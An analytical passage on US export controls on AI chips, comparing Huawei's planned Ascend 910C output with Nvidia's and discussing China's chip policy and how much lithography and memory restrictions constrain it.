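Huawei is making more chips. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that the company planned to produce about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C processors in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. A 910C has about 0.8 of the total processing performance of an H100, so the planned output would equal about 470,000 H100s, less than Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Some of Huawei's processors also contain the parts that TSMC made for a hidden customer, so its sales can overstate what Chinese factories can produce.

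Nvidia's output is growing faster than Huawei's. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's AI chips that year would provide about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's, falling to about 2 per cent in 2027. He favours strict controls, and his forecast relies on Huawei's published plans and on assumptions about its factories. But Huawei would have to exceed those plans many times over to come close to Nvidia.

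It is harder to know what China would have done without the controls. It set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014 and announced ambitious targets for domestic production in 2015, years before the United States restricted AI chips. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese officials had told customs officers not to let Nvidia's H200 in, and they approved some purchases only later that month. If American controls were the main reason for buying Huawei's chips, these officials should have welcomed the chance to buy Nvidia's again. China seems to want its own chips even when it can buy better ones, so ending the controls would probably slow its efforts less than Huang suggested.

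Controls on chips help Huawei, because Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia give it orders, money and engineers who learn to use its software. Restrictions on lithography machines and advanced memory limit how many of those orders Huawei can fill. Controlling chips alone would therefore help Huawei most, while machine controls hold it back only until China can build comparable equipment. A Shanghai company began to mass-produce immersion lithography machines in 2026. If Chinese chipmakers can use them in volume, more Dutch and Japanese restrictions on that type of machine will achieve little, and the remaining advantage will be in extreme ultraviolet machines and memory.
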